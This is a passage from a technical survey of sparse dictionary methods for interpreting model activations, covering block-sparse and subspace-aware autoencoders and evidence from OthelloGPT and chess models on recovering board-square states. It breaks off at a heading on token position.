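A square has exactly one state, but a model may assign probability to more than one. If it assigns 0.5 to "mine", 0.3 to "yours" and 0.2 to "empty", and its activation is the average of the triangle's three corners with these weights, then the activation lies inside the triangle.

With one latent per value and the bias at the centre, the three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.2 from every weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The "mine" latent then fires at 0.3, the "yours" latent at 0.1, and the "empty" latent is silent. If the bias is at "empty" instead, "mine" fires at 0.5 and "yours" at 0.3. In both cases, latents for two mutually exclusive values fire together, so an analyst who assumes that a latent fires only when its value is true would conclude that the square is both mine and yours.

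If the probabilities a model assigns are spread over the whole triangle, no thin band holds most of the points and no rotation makes the coordinates independent. The feature is then irreducible, even though the variable itself is the same. The case for a block is therefore stronger for variables about which a model is often uncertain. For example, the moves of an Othello game fully determine the board, so a good model should rarely be uncertain about it, whereas an essay's stance may stay ambiguous for several paragraphs.

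The activations for a value can also spread into a cloud when the value is certain. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in prompts that stressed aspects such as their category or emotional associations. In 23 language models, each word's activation shifted by its own amount and in its own direction. The most common direction explained only 7–15% of the variance in these shifts. Part of the spread may, however, belong to other features of the context.

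### Belief simplices among SAE latents

Earlier, Shai and colleagues (2024) showed that small transformers can store graded beliefs in this way. They trained the transformers on data from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. The transformers' activations formed a simplex with one corner per state, and an activation's position in it gave the probability of each state.

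In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for such simplices in an ordinary language model, Gemma 2 9B. Levinson grouped the decoder directions of a layer 20 SAE with 16,384 latents into 512 or 768 clusters, each close to a small subspace. For each candidate cluster, Levinson used an autoencoder called AANet to fit a simplex to the cluster's combined contribution to the activation. Thirteen clusters looked like simplices with three or four corners. Three of the random groups of latents used for comparison passed the same screening.

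A simplex shape can arise even if the latents just divide a set of contexts among themselves, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the next token better than any single latent does. Levinson ran the test on the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most, once for points near the corners and once for points in the interior. Of the 13 clusters, three passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two passed both tests, so five passed at least one. In the reported figures, no random group passed either test, although a caption in the paper mentions one that did.

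The clearest case was a cluster of 26 latents. Near the corners, position in the triangle explained 61% of the variance in token log-probabilities, and the best latent explained 54%. In the interior, they explained about 24% and 16%. Some advantage for position is unsurprising, because it consists of two numbers and a latent's strength is only one. Position had no advantage in the random groups, where it also consisted of two numbers, which counts against this explanation, but there were only three such groups. Comparing position with all the cluster's latents together would be a stricter test. Levinson also couldn't find reliable meanings for the corners of this cluster.

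A cluster of six latents was easier to interpret, and its corners seemed to represent third, first and second person. Moving the model's activation towards a corner to produce the intended kind of text scored 0.419, the highest in the study, but random groups scored up to 0.358. Of the 10,536 examples near a corner, 8,258 were near the second-person corner, yet a judging model rarely classified those as second person, so this corner may be a default state. In the interior, where graded belief should matter most, position predicted nothing and the best latent explained 9%. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they fall well short of showing that Gemma represents probabilities over a categorical variable in these clusters.

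### A planted variable with eight states

Nobody knows the true hidden variable in natural text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short, ordinary-looking documents (about 102 million tokens) while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at every token. The active direction was the variable's state, which at each token stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

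A 110-million-parameter transformer then learned to predict this text without access to Gemma or to the states. For comparison, Jerpelea calculated what an ideal observer would believe, given full knowledge of Gemma and the ring. If bₜ(j) is the observer's probability for state j after token xₜ, then

bₜ(j) ∝ Pⱼ(xₜ | earlier text) × Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i)Tᵢⱼ

Here Pⱼ is Gemma's prediction when steered along direction j, and Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j. A linear probe then tried to read these beliefs from the student's activations. One control student learned from unsteered text, and another from text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven:

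| | R² with the ideal beliefs | Accuracy on the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 0.762 |
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Student trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Student trained on unsteered text | low | above chance |

Even the ideal observer was wrong about a quarter of the time, so some uncertainty is unavoidable, and the ring student's activations reflect a good part of it. The first two students did equally well before the first change of state in a document, when knowing the ring does not help. The ring student's advantage therefore seems to come from having learned which states follow which.

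Jerpelea also examined how the eight states are arranged. Averaging the student's activations over all tokens in each state produced a clear ring, but this could be an artefact, because tokens shortly after a change may still carry traces of the previous state. With only the tokens before the first change, the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation. But a fitted plane in which the states lie in ring order still captured 38% of the variance at layer 11. The true order fitted best of all 2,520 possible orders, whereas in both control students it ranked in the middle.

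The ring is a mild effect, though. If the eight averages were the corners of a regular simplex, any such plane would hold 2/7 of the variance, or 29%. The student seems to store something close to eight separate values, with neighbours pulled slightly together. A list of eight latents would show this closeness only in the cosines between their directions, whereas a block would show it directly. Jerpelea didn't train a dictionary on the student or test whether the student uses the ring, so the experiment is stronger evidence for graded belief than for any particular dictionary.

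### Why single directions can multiply

Dalili and Mahdavi make the strong form of the argument precise. Take a feature that occupies d dimensions with strength t, and a dictionary that may use at most k latents for it at once, where k is smaller than d. To keep every error below ε, the number of latents N must satisfy

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. With one active latent and a feature that fills a circle, 16 directions keep the error within 10% of t, and 32 keep it within 5%. (This lets a latent take either sign. Non-negative latents need about twice as many.) In six dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. The bound grows exponentially with the dimension, but d latents are enough once d of them may be active together.

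The proof assumes that the feature takes every position within some patch of directions. A one-hot variable doesn't meet this assumption because it has only K positions, which K latents reproduce exactly. Graded belief can meet it, but this matters little for an Othello square, because three latents, with at most two active at once, reach every point in the triangle of possible beliefs. When Dalili and Mahdavi halved the number of active latents from 64 to 32 in a test on synthetic data, the number of latents that shared a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647, while the number for four-dimensional features stayed near 8.

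Their other argument concerns the L1 penalty and applies even when a small set of latents can reconstruct everything. Suppose two latents have perpendicular unit directions v₁ and v₂. With squared error halved and a penalty of weight λ, the best code makes each active latent fire too weakly by λ. If both are active, the error is λ(v₁ + v₂). A new latent lowers the loss if the dot product of its unit direction with the error is greater than λ. For a direction halfway between v₁ and v₂, the dot product is 1.41λ, so adding the latent lowers the loss. If only v₁ is active, the error is λv₁ and the dot product is 0.71λ, so adding the latent doesn't lower the loss.

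The penalty thus creates in-between latents when a model mixes values, but doesn't affect clear-cut values. A variable whose values a model often mixes may get latents for "mine", "yours" and "mine or yours". Dalili and Mahdavi point out that this argument doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

### Subspace-Aware SAEs

Their alternative, the Subspace-Aware SAE, divides the latents into groups of r. Each group k has an encoder Eₖ and a decoder Dₖ. On every input h, the method computes the r coordinates Eₖh for each group, keeps the s groups whose coordinates have the greatest length, and adds up their outputs DₖEₖh. Training minimises the average of

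‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(‖D₁E₁‖\* + ‖D₂E₂‖\* + …)

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The starred norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the group uses each of its dimensions. This term pushes groups to give up dimensions they don't need. Activating a group costs the same wherever the point lies inside it, so there is no reward for in-between directions.

On GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token. They compared these with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had equally many decoder directions and 120 active latents:

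| Measure | Best of the three SAEs | Subspace-Aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Absorption in ten families, such as weekdays and countries | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in naming the family member present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Share of the model's performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of predictions from a verbal description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The groups reconstruct activations slightly less well. Short descriptions also fit them less well, which makes sense if one group covers several values. The lower absorption on families is harder to interpret, because Dalili and Mahdavi scored a whole group as one unit but each ordinary latent separately. A dictionary with one latent per weekday and no general "weekday" latent can show high absorption on such a test even if it represents every weekday. When they reduced the groups from six directions to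 two, absorption in families rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE.

The test of naming members also disadvantages SAEs that use one latent per value, because it allowed an SAE at most six latents, chosen for how well they detect the family as a whole. Six perfect month latents would identify six months and leave the other six indistinguishable, so accuracy could be at most 58% if all months are equally common. The result still shows that a group chosen to detect a family usually also contains the member's identity, so an analyst needs to find only one element instead of twelve.

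Groups also affect what a model writes. Dalili and Mahdavi removed the subspace of a single group from the activation in Mistral-7B, a larger open model. On prompts that called for a month name, the probability that the next token was one fell from 86% to 41%. Removing random directions had no effect. The group therefore matters for predicting month names as a family, but the experiment didn't try to turn one month into another.

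### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues reach a similar design from a statistical model. They assume that each block is usually off, and that when it is on, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball. With Gaussian noise, the most probable code z for an activation x is then the one that minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

Searching all combinations of blocks is infeasible, so they offer three approximations. The vanilla version keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors. The Grassmannian version does the same, but it makes the directions within a block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The group-lasso version shortens every block's coordinates by a fixed amount θ and switches off blocks shorter than that:

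z_g → max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0) × z_g

On synthetic sums of lines, circles, spheres and similar shapes, a single block explained 93–97% of the variance of its feature, while a single latent in a TopK SAE explained about 53%. Fel and colleagues also counted the bits needed to describe the activations of DINOv3, an image model. Blocks of two to four directions needed fewer bits than single directions, and even blocks with more than four directions used only about three dimensions on average.

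Part of the saving comes from having fewer active elements to identify. With 4,096 blocks of three, identifying 20 active blocks takes about 179 bits, while identifying 60 active latents out of 12,288 takes about 543. But a dictionary with one latent per value needs only 20 active latents for 20 three-valued variables, which takes about 211 bits. The extra 32 bits specify which of the three values each variable has, and a block dictionary has to encode the same information in its coordinates. This part of the argument for blocks therefore doesn't apply to clear-cut categories. It still applies to features that vary continuously, such as the orientation of a curve, which are mostly what Fel and colleagues found in vision models.

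In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the Grassmannian version on a harder synthetic set of 64 lines and 64 curved shapes, with four present at a time. On average, blocks explained 77% of a feature's variance, while single SAE latents explained 36%. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its figure to 65%. When features tended to occur together, the grouped latents dropped to 59%, while the blocks stayed at 77%.

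Some features still split, usually across two blocks that covered perpendicular parts of the same shape, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. When eight blocks could be active instead of four, every feature split. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. They also found that most features in the image models DINOv3 and CLIP were spread over several blocks. Blocks therefore reduce splitting but don't eliminate it, so a block found for a variable may hold only part of that variable.

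### Making the values compete

None of these block methods requires the values to be exclusive. A two-dimensional block for an Othello square can output any point in the plane, including points outside the triangle, which correspond to no possible belief. If an analyst sees three tight clusters, the exclusivity comes from the data rather than from the dictionary.

Mixture models do build it in. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, trains an encoder whose units each compute a distance dⱼ to the input, with small distances for good matches. The main part of the loss is

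L = −log Σ exp(−dⱼ)

and its gradient with respect to dⱼ is

rⱼ = exp(−dⱼ) / Σ exp(−dₖ)

These *responsibilities* sum to one, so a unit can take a larger share of an input only if others take less. Units that match an input well also learn most from it. This loss alone lets all the units collapse, so Oursland also penalizes units that barely vary and units that duplicate each other. On images of digits, a classifier using the learned units reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE with twice as many parameters.

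An image of a digit suits this method because it has essentially one categorical variable. A language model's activation contains many at once, and competition among all units would make the states of different squares compete with each other. Fel and colleagues showed this problem with a different mixture method, which assumes that each activation comes from one subspace rather than a sum of several. On synthetic data built from such sums, its blocks explained only 38% of their features' variance. The figure rose to 88% when they added the subspaces' contributions.

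A method would suit categorical variables better if it made the values within each block compete and summed the blocks. The block methods above sum the blocks but have no competition within them, while Oursland's method has competition but doesn't sum over blocks.

### What a block leaves to the analyst

Researchers have to choose the block size before training. Two dimensions are enough for an Othello square, but the first letter of a word may need 26. A variable that is too big for one block has to be split across blocks, while a block that is too large can take in several variables. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three unrelated one-dimensional features in a single block. They tried four ways of training blocks of different sizes together, and none sorted the features into blocks of the right size. Dalili and Mahdavi's penalty helps somewhat. On synthetic data, it reduced the average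 number of dimensions that groups used for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still too many. It left groups for eight-dimensional features almost unchanged.

The analyst also has to interpret each trained block. Its individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating them changes neither the reconstruction nor which blocks are chosen. Fel and colleagues treat the length of a block's coordinate vector as the strength of the concept, then look for the main directions of variation among the block's outputs. For a categorical variable, the analyst must also check that the clusters in a block belong to one variable. One of Dalili and Mahdavi's groups in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. It is unclear whether the group represents one variable, "kind of time expression", or four that happen to share a block.

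Analysts can also group the latents of an ordinary SAE after training. Engels and colleagues link latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity, which works for features that many neighbouring latents cover. Their method can miss the values of an always-on variable, because the latents for those values may point away from each other. Levinson's method avoids this problem by looking for latents that share a subspace.

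Most of the direct evidence that blocks recover whole features comes from image models and synthetic shapes, and few of those features are categorical. The main evidence from language models is Dalili and Mahdavi's work on GPT-2 small and Mistral-7B. The ten families they test include weekdays, colours, languages and animals, all of which are absent from most tokens, so the tests don't cover variables that have a value on every input.

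## Do dictionaries recover the contents of a board square?

The three views disagree about whether dictionaries recover single values where researchers know the truth, whether the model stores those values separately, and whether a dictionary's errors change what an auditor concludes. Board games provide evidence on recovery and storage because a program can replay any game and label every square exactly. Storage matters because missing a unit that the model doesn't use isn't a failure of the dictionary. Dorrell thinks researchers need tools that separate what an SAE imposes from what a network contains before they can judge whether networks store features as directions at all.

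### How the models store the board

OthelloGPT receives only a list of moves and has to infer who owns each disc. As described earlier, linear probes read the labels mine, yours and empty almost perfectly but do much worse with black, white and empty. Suppose the model adds +1 along some direction when a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 before Black's moves and −1 before White's. To recover the colour, a probe would have to reverse its reading on alternate moves, which a linear probe can't do because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations.

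A linear probe for disc colour can still identify empty squares. The average square is empty at about 47% of moves, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time, close to what the linear probes of Nanda and colleagues achieved. Non-linear probes, which can combine ownership with whose turn it is, reached 98.7% on the same colours. The model's activations therefore contain the colour information, but encode it relative to the player whose turn it is. This suits the model's task, since the legality of a move depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

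Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in a chess model with the same architecture as OthelloGPT, trained on the text of 16 million human games ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" and so on). Linear probes could recover the board from its activations when pieces were labeled "mine" and "yours", but not when they were labeled "white" and "black".

Whether an Othello square is empty is easier to compute than which player owns the disc on it. Discs never leave the board, so a square is empty exactly when its name hasn't yet appeared in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy this information forward, and that a probe could then separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Ownership also depends on every capture since the disc was placed, and probe accuracy on all three states (empty or owned by either player) reached 99% only several layers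 later.

The model also uses these directions. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along a square's "mine" or "yours" direction, OthelloGPT's predicted moves mostly changed to those that would be legal on the altered board. Wrong predictions averaged 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the push. Pushing towards "empty" worked even better, with an average of 0.02 errors. This favours treating single values as units, because moving along one value's direction has the effect expected of that value. The result is also consistent with blocks, since a plane that contains all three states also contains these directions.

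To test whether the model keeps other copies of a square's state, Singh and colleagues removed the two directions in which a probe separates the three states, then trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. It is puzzling that the new probe did so badly, because Nanda and colleagues got 61.8% by guessing each square's most common state at each move. Still, the drop suggests that little linear information about a square lies outside the plane of the two removed directions. This is expected under the third view, but three latents 120 degrees apart would also fit in that plane.

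Angles between directions are weaker evidence. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao and colleagues found opposing probe directions for exclusive classes of moves, but the opposition partly comes from how they computed the directions. They subtracted the average of the four directions, for legal moves and three kinds of rule violation, before comparing them. Four directions of equal length that sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/3, regardless of the model. Cao and colleagues also subtracted a "legal" direction when computing the "illegal" one, which made it likely to point away from "legal". These results are compatible with all three views.

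### Nine latents out of 180

In 2024, researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 6 of their own OthelloGPT and looked for latents that track single squares. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, which gives 192 states to find. The researchers scored each latent by its AUROC, the probability that it fires more strongly on a random position with a given state than on a random position without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes scored above 0.9 on 180 of the states, all except the 12 for the centre squares.

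Only nine latents passed the same threshold, and all nine were for "empty". The best latent for an owned disc scored 0.86 and tracked a corner. Corner discs can't be captured, so their owner depends only on who played there. The SAE therefore recovered some of the values that are easiest to compute and almost none that depend on captures. When the researchers let the encoder and decoder have different weights and also tried earlier layers, the count rose to 33 of 180. This partly supports the view that better training can repair the dictionary, although most of the values were still missing.

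The experiment had several weaknesses:

- The researchers trained their model on 640,000 games, compared with 20 million for the original, and 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01%.
- Their probes misread 10% of squares, so the board was less clearly present in the activations.
- The SAE left 17% of the variance unexplained and had no decoder bias, so it had nowhere to store a default value.

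But a poor model can't be the whole explanation, because a separate group that trained SAEs on the original OthelloGPT found very similar results at layer 6. The SAE also had enough active latents. About 122 were active at each move, and a dictionary with one latent for each value of each square would need only 64 active at a time.

The AUROC threshold may have been too low for "empty". A latent that tracked only the number of moves played would have an AUROC of 0.83 on a square that is equally likely to fill at any point in the game. It would score higher on squares that usually fill early, such as those next to the centre, where the SAE's "empty" latents repeatedly appeared. The researchers confirmed by inspection that at least one of these latents did track its square.

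A more basic objection is that the contents of a square may not be the natural unit in layer 6. By then the model is mainly computing legal moves, which depend on several squares at once. Another researcher reported that SAEs on middle layers had more latents for single squares, while those on later layers had more for combinations of neighbouring squares. The original experiment also found combinations, including a latent that fired when five particular squares in a line all held white discs, and more weakly when the neighbouring line of five did.

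### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues separated two questions that counting latents had conflated. They trained more than 500 SAEs each for Othello and chess, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents per SAE, on layer 6 activations from the original OthelloGPT and the chess model. They defined 128 properties for Othello and 768 for chess, each of the form "this square holds my disc" or "this square holds my knight".

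*Coverage* measures whether single latents match single properties. For each property, it takes the F1 of the best latent, and then it averages these scores over all properties:

coverage = average over properties g of (highest F1 of any latent for g)

*Board reconstruction* measures whether the latents jointly identify the whole board:

1. On 1,000 games, list for each latent every property that holds in at least 95% of the positions where the latent fires.
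2. On another 1,000 games, mark a property as present whenever at least one latent with that property on its list fires.
3. Compare the marked board with the real one, compute the F1, and average over positions.

A conjunction latent has several properties on its list. For example, a latent for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" helps identify both pieces.

The best scores were:

| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
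|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Together, the SAEs' latents contain most of the information about the board, but single latents match single properties poorly. If a latent has no false positives, its precision is 1 and its F1 is 2r/(1 + r), where r is its recall. An F1 of 0.52 then means a recall of 0.35, so such a latent for "mine" would not fire in about two thirds of the positions where the square is "mine".

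Several latents of this kind can together identify the value. If each one fires independently in 35% of the cases, at least one of seven will fire in 95% of them. The dictionaries had at least 32 latents per Othello property, which is more than enough.

A dictionary can have perfect reconstruction and very low coverage. Suppose the board is divided into 16 groups of four squares, and each group has one latent for every combination of states. There are 81 combinations per group, so the dictionary needs at most 1,296 latents and activates 16 at a time, one per group, instead of 64, one per square. Reconstruction would be perfect, but "mine" on any one square would be split across 27 of its group's 81 latents. If the combinations were equally common, each of those 27 latents would have a recall of 1/27 and an F1 of about 0.07 for "mine" on that square. The SAEs' actual coverage is far higher,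 so they lie somewhere between one latent per value and one latent per combination.

The scores leave out empty squares, so none of the nine "empty" latents from the earlier experiment would have raised the coverage score. For the same reason, the scores can't show whether "empty" has its own latents or is a default value stored in the bias.

For chess, Karvonen and colleagues also left out pieces on their starting squares. Most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so the move number alone is enough to predict much of the board. An SAE on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, reached a reconstruction score of 0.52 with these pieces included and 0.01 without them.

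### A dispute about the 0.52

The Othello coverage score may understate how well single latents classify board properties. Cao and colleagues used the same scoring suite and report that it excludes the 64 "empty" properties but still divides by all 192. The maximum possible score would then be 128/192, or 0.667. If this also applies to the published score of 0.52, the average F1 over the 128 included properties was 0.78, which at perfect precision means a recall of 0.64.

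The published evidence is mixed on whether the cap applied. The formula that Karvonen and colleagues give divides only by the number of properties scored, and their probes reached 0.99, which would be impossible under the cap unless the probes were scored with different code. But the random model's score is consistent with the cap. On an average square, "mine" and "yours" each hold about a quarter of the time, so a latent that fires in every position has an F1 of about 0.4 for either. Averaging over 192 properties instead of 128 lowers this to 0.27, which matches the random model's score.

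The correction changes how severe the problem is. With a recall of 0.64, the best latent for a value would be a useful but incomplete detector, and three independent latents would cover 95% of cases. With a recall of 0.35, the best latent would miss most cases. The chess score of 0.48 depends less on this dispute, because "empty" is only one of 13 possible states of a chess square.

On either reading, these results are evidence against the claim that SAEs trained on many always-on variables learn one latent per value. They match what the second view predicts, since the values are present but spread across narrower latents. Karvonen and colleagues improved coverage by changing the training penalty. Their method, *p-annealing*, starts with the ordinary L1 penalty and gradually changes it into one that depends more on how many latents are active than on how strongly they fire. Larger dictionaries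 also scored better on both measures, even when their reconstruction and sparsity were the same by the usual measures.

### Whose conjunctions are they?

A conjunction latent could result from the sparsity penalty, as described earlier, or reflect a feature that the model itself computes. OthelloGPT contains neurons that respond to combinations of squares, which gives the second explanation some support.

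Singh and colleagues described each neuron with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds a disc of the player to move. This is the condition for a legal move that captures one disc diagonally.

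Singh and colleagues tested whether the model uses these neurons by switching off the ones for a given pattern. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, a move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore matter for their own patterns, but in most positions other parts of the model kept the move likely.

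Nanda and colleagues found another sign that OthelloGPT doesn't always work out the full board before the legal moves. In the second half of the game, the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty.

An SAE on layer 6 therefore reads activations that contain both the states of single squares and the results of rules about several squares, so some of its conjunction latents may be faithful to the model. Low coverage alone can't show that sparsity has distorted the board, because a perfect dictionary of this layer would also contain conjunction latents. But a perfect dictionary should contain latents for single squares as well, because shifting the activations along those squares' directions changes the model's moves. An SAE with only conjunction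 latents is missing this part of the model's board representation.

A closer test would compare the conjunction latents with the patterns that make moves legal. A latent for "empty, yours, mine" along a diagonal probably reflects the model's own computation, whereas a latent for four neighbouring squares with no bearing on any particular move more likely results from the sparsity penalty and the disc patterns common in the games. Karvonen and colleagues' scores don't distinguish between these cases.

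Some chess latents also don't correspond to single squares. One fires whenever a rook threatens a queen, wherever the pieces are. Another fires for a knight on e2 or e7, which are mirror-image squares for White and Black. Both latents have a clear meaning, but neither would score well as a detector for a single square.

### Newer comparisons of SAEs

Later work has not removed the gap between single latents and the whole dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear benefit from Matryoshka SAEs on these models. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on layer 5 of OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 latents and an L0 of roughly 180 to 260. Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so at similar sparsity the design strongly affected how much of the board an analyst could recover from precise latents, which favours the second view. In their wider sweep of training settings, coverage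 levelled off at about 0.5, or about 0.75 after correcting for the cap they describe. All eight dictionaries could activate far more than 64 latents at once, so a shortage of active latents doesn't explain why single values remain hard to find.

Latents can be useful even if they don't match single values. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how much the activations changed from one move to the next. This had an AUROC of 0.68 with the original activations and 0.75 with the latents of the best SAE, and it didn't require interpreting the latents.

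Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT learns layer by layer*, view SAEs more favourably, arguing that they reveal more distinct features than linear probes do. They trained SAEs from ten random starting points on each layer of OthelloGPT and mapped the squares whose state at least some latents tracked. In the first layer these were mostly corners and edges, while in later layers the central squares became more prominent. But they counted any latent with an AUROC above 0.7. A latent that tracked only the number of moves played would pass that threshold for "empty" on many squares. Their latents for discs that can no longer be captured also varied between two training runs. The maps may show where information about the board appears, but they are weak evidence that any latent represents one value.

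### A model with one token per square

The results are different when each activation corresponds to a single square. Leela Chess Zero, a grandmaster-level chess network, receives the board itself and has a separate token for each of the 64 squares. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained *transcoders* on it, which are sparse dictionaries that learn to reproduce the output of part of a layer from that part's input.

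In the first layer, one latent fired on squares with an opponent's knight and another on squares with the player's own pawns, both with 100% precision and recall. This fits the first view and the theory behind it, which supports one latent per value when there is only one variable. But the contents of the square are part of the token's input here, so the network doesn't have to infer them from a list of moves. Lin and colleagues also chose these two latents as examples, so they don't show that every piece has one.

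Deeper in the network, precise latents often had low recall. In layer 14, a latent for the chosen move's destination square had 99.2% precision and 78.7% recall. A latent for the square the piece would leave had 88.0% precision but only 1.7% recall. Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to feature splitting. Single latents therefore recovered values perfectly when the network received them directly, but less reliably when it had to compute them.

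### Squares and contents as separate factors

Neither separate latents nor separate blocks record that "empty" means the same thing on every square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, designed a probe for OthelloGPT that does. It learns one vector rₛ for each square s and one vector f_c for each state c, and all squares share the same three state vectors. A linear map M turns the activation h into a table of numbers B, and the probe scores each pairing of a square and a state:

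B = M(h)

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

To read a square, the probe multiplies the table by that square's vector, compares the result with the three state vectors, and predicts the state with the highest score. This scheme uses a *tensor product representation*, an older proposal for how a network could bind roles (here the squares) to the things that fill them (the states).

The probe reached 99% accuracy when it represented each square with 52 numbers and each state with two. It used 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for ordinary linear probes. One number per state was not enough, as expected if the three states form a triangle. One dimension of this triangle separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates "mine" from "yours".

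The saving comes from structure that the squares share. If each square had its own independent plane, the board would take up 128 dimensions. The table B has only 52 × 2 = 104 entries, so the planes must overlap. When Lee and colleagues used a standard method to compress the ordinary probes to the same number of parameters as the new probe, the accuracy of the ordinary probes fell to 85%. This comparison somewhat favours the new probe, because it was trained with that number of parameters, whereas the ordinary probes were compressed only after training.

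The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. When Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on artificial activations that gave each square and state a random direction, these distances explained 24%. The games and the design of the probe therefore account for some of the pattern, but not all of it.

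Lee and colleagues changed the state of a square by replacing its old state vector with the new one in the table and converting the difference back into a change in the activation. OthelloGPT then predicted the moves for the altered board with almost no errors, even after changes to several squares. But ordinary linear probes worked about as well in this test. Multiplying out the new probe also gives nearly the same direction for each square and state as training a linear probe for it.

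Lee and colleagues' probe shows that OthelloGPT can be described as storing squares and states as separate factors. It doesn't show that the model computes with these factors, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model stores them separately. With 64 numbers per square instead of 52, the probe can rewrite the ordinary probes in another form, so its accuracy alone would not show that the factors are separate in the model.

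The result supports the third view in one respect, because two dimensions describe the states of each square. It goes beyond that view because all the squares share the same two dimensions. A block dictionary could learn a plane for each square, but nothing would align "empty" in one plane with "empty" in another, so an analyst would have to label the clusters separately for each of the 64 squares. However, the probe has an advantage over any dictionary, because it is given the labels and the division into squares and states in advance.

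None of the tests of block dictionaries described earlier used board games. Training one on OthelloGPT would compare the views directly. If blocks are the right unit, the dictionary should learn a block with three clusters for each square and score well on all three states, including "empty". If it instead learned blocks for groups of neighbouring squares, that would be evidence that the conjunctions in ordinary SAEs come from sparsity or the model's own features rather than from the use of single directions.

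## Is token position a set of values or a curve?

Each token has one position, so token position is an always-on variable, like the state of an Othello square. But it has hundreds or thousands of possible values, and unlike the three states of a square, they are ordered, so position 57 is closer to 58 than to 5. If a model gives neighbouring positions similar vectors, these vectors lie along a curve rather than at the corners of a simplex, and there is less reason for a dictionary to have a separate latent for each position.

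### Why order produces a curve

Month names formed a circle in the networks of Prieto and colleagues because neighbouring months share passages. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a more general result. If how much more often than chance two words appear together depends only on the distance between their values, as it roughly does for months, the word vectors learned from these statistics consist of waves. For month number x, the coordinates are

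a₁cos(2πx/12), a₁sin(2πx/12), a₂cos(4πx/12), a₂sin(4πx/12), …

where the amplitudes a₁, a₂, … shrink. The first two coordinates draw a circle through the months, and the later ones add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve. These predictions matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a language model. The geometry survived even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

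A dictionary can cover a circle with few latents or many. Suppose the latents point outwards from the centre of a circle of radius 1, with an angle α between neighbours. Two neighbouring latents can together reconstruct any point between them, and their total strength, averaged around the circle, is

tan(α/2) / (α/2)

with α in radians. This comes to 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24, so each extra latent reduces the L1 penalty by less. Each latent fires on an arc that reaches to the next direction on either side, and two latents are active at almost every point. Researchers call this arrangement *tiling*. In a one-hot code, two active latents would mean an error or an undecided model. In a tiling, their relative strengths tell the analyst where the point lies between them.

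### About fifty latents for 128 positions

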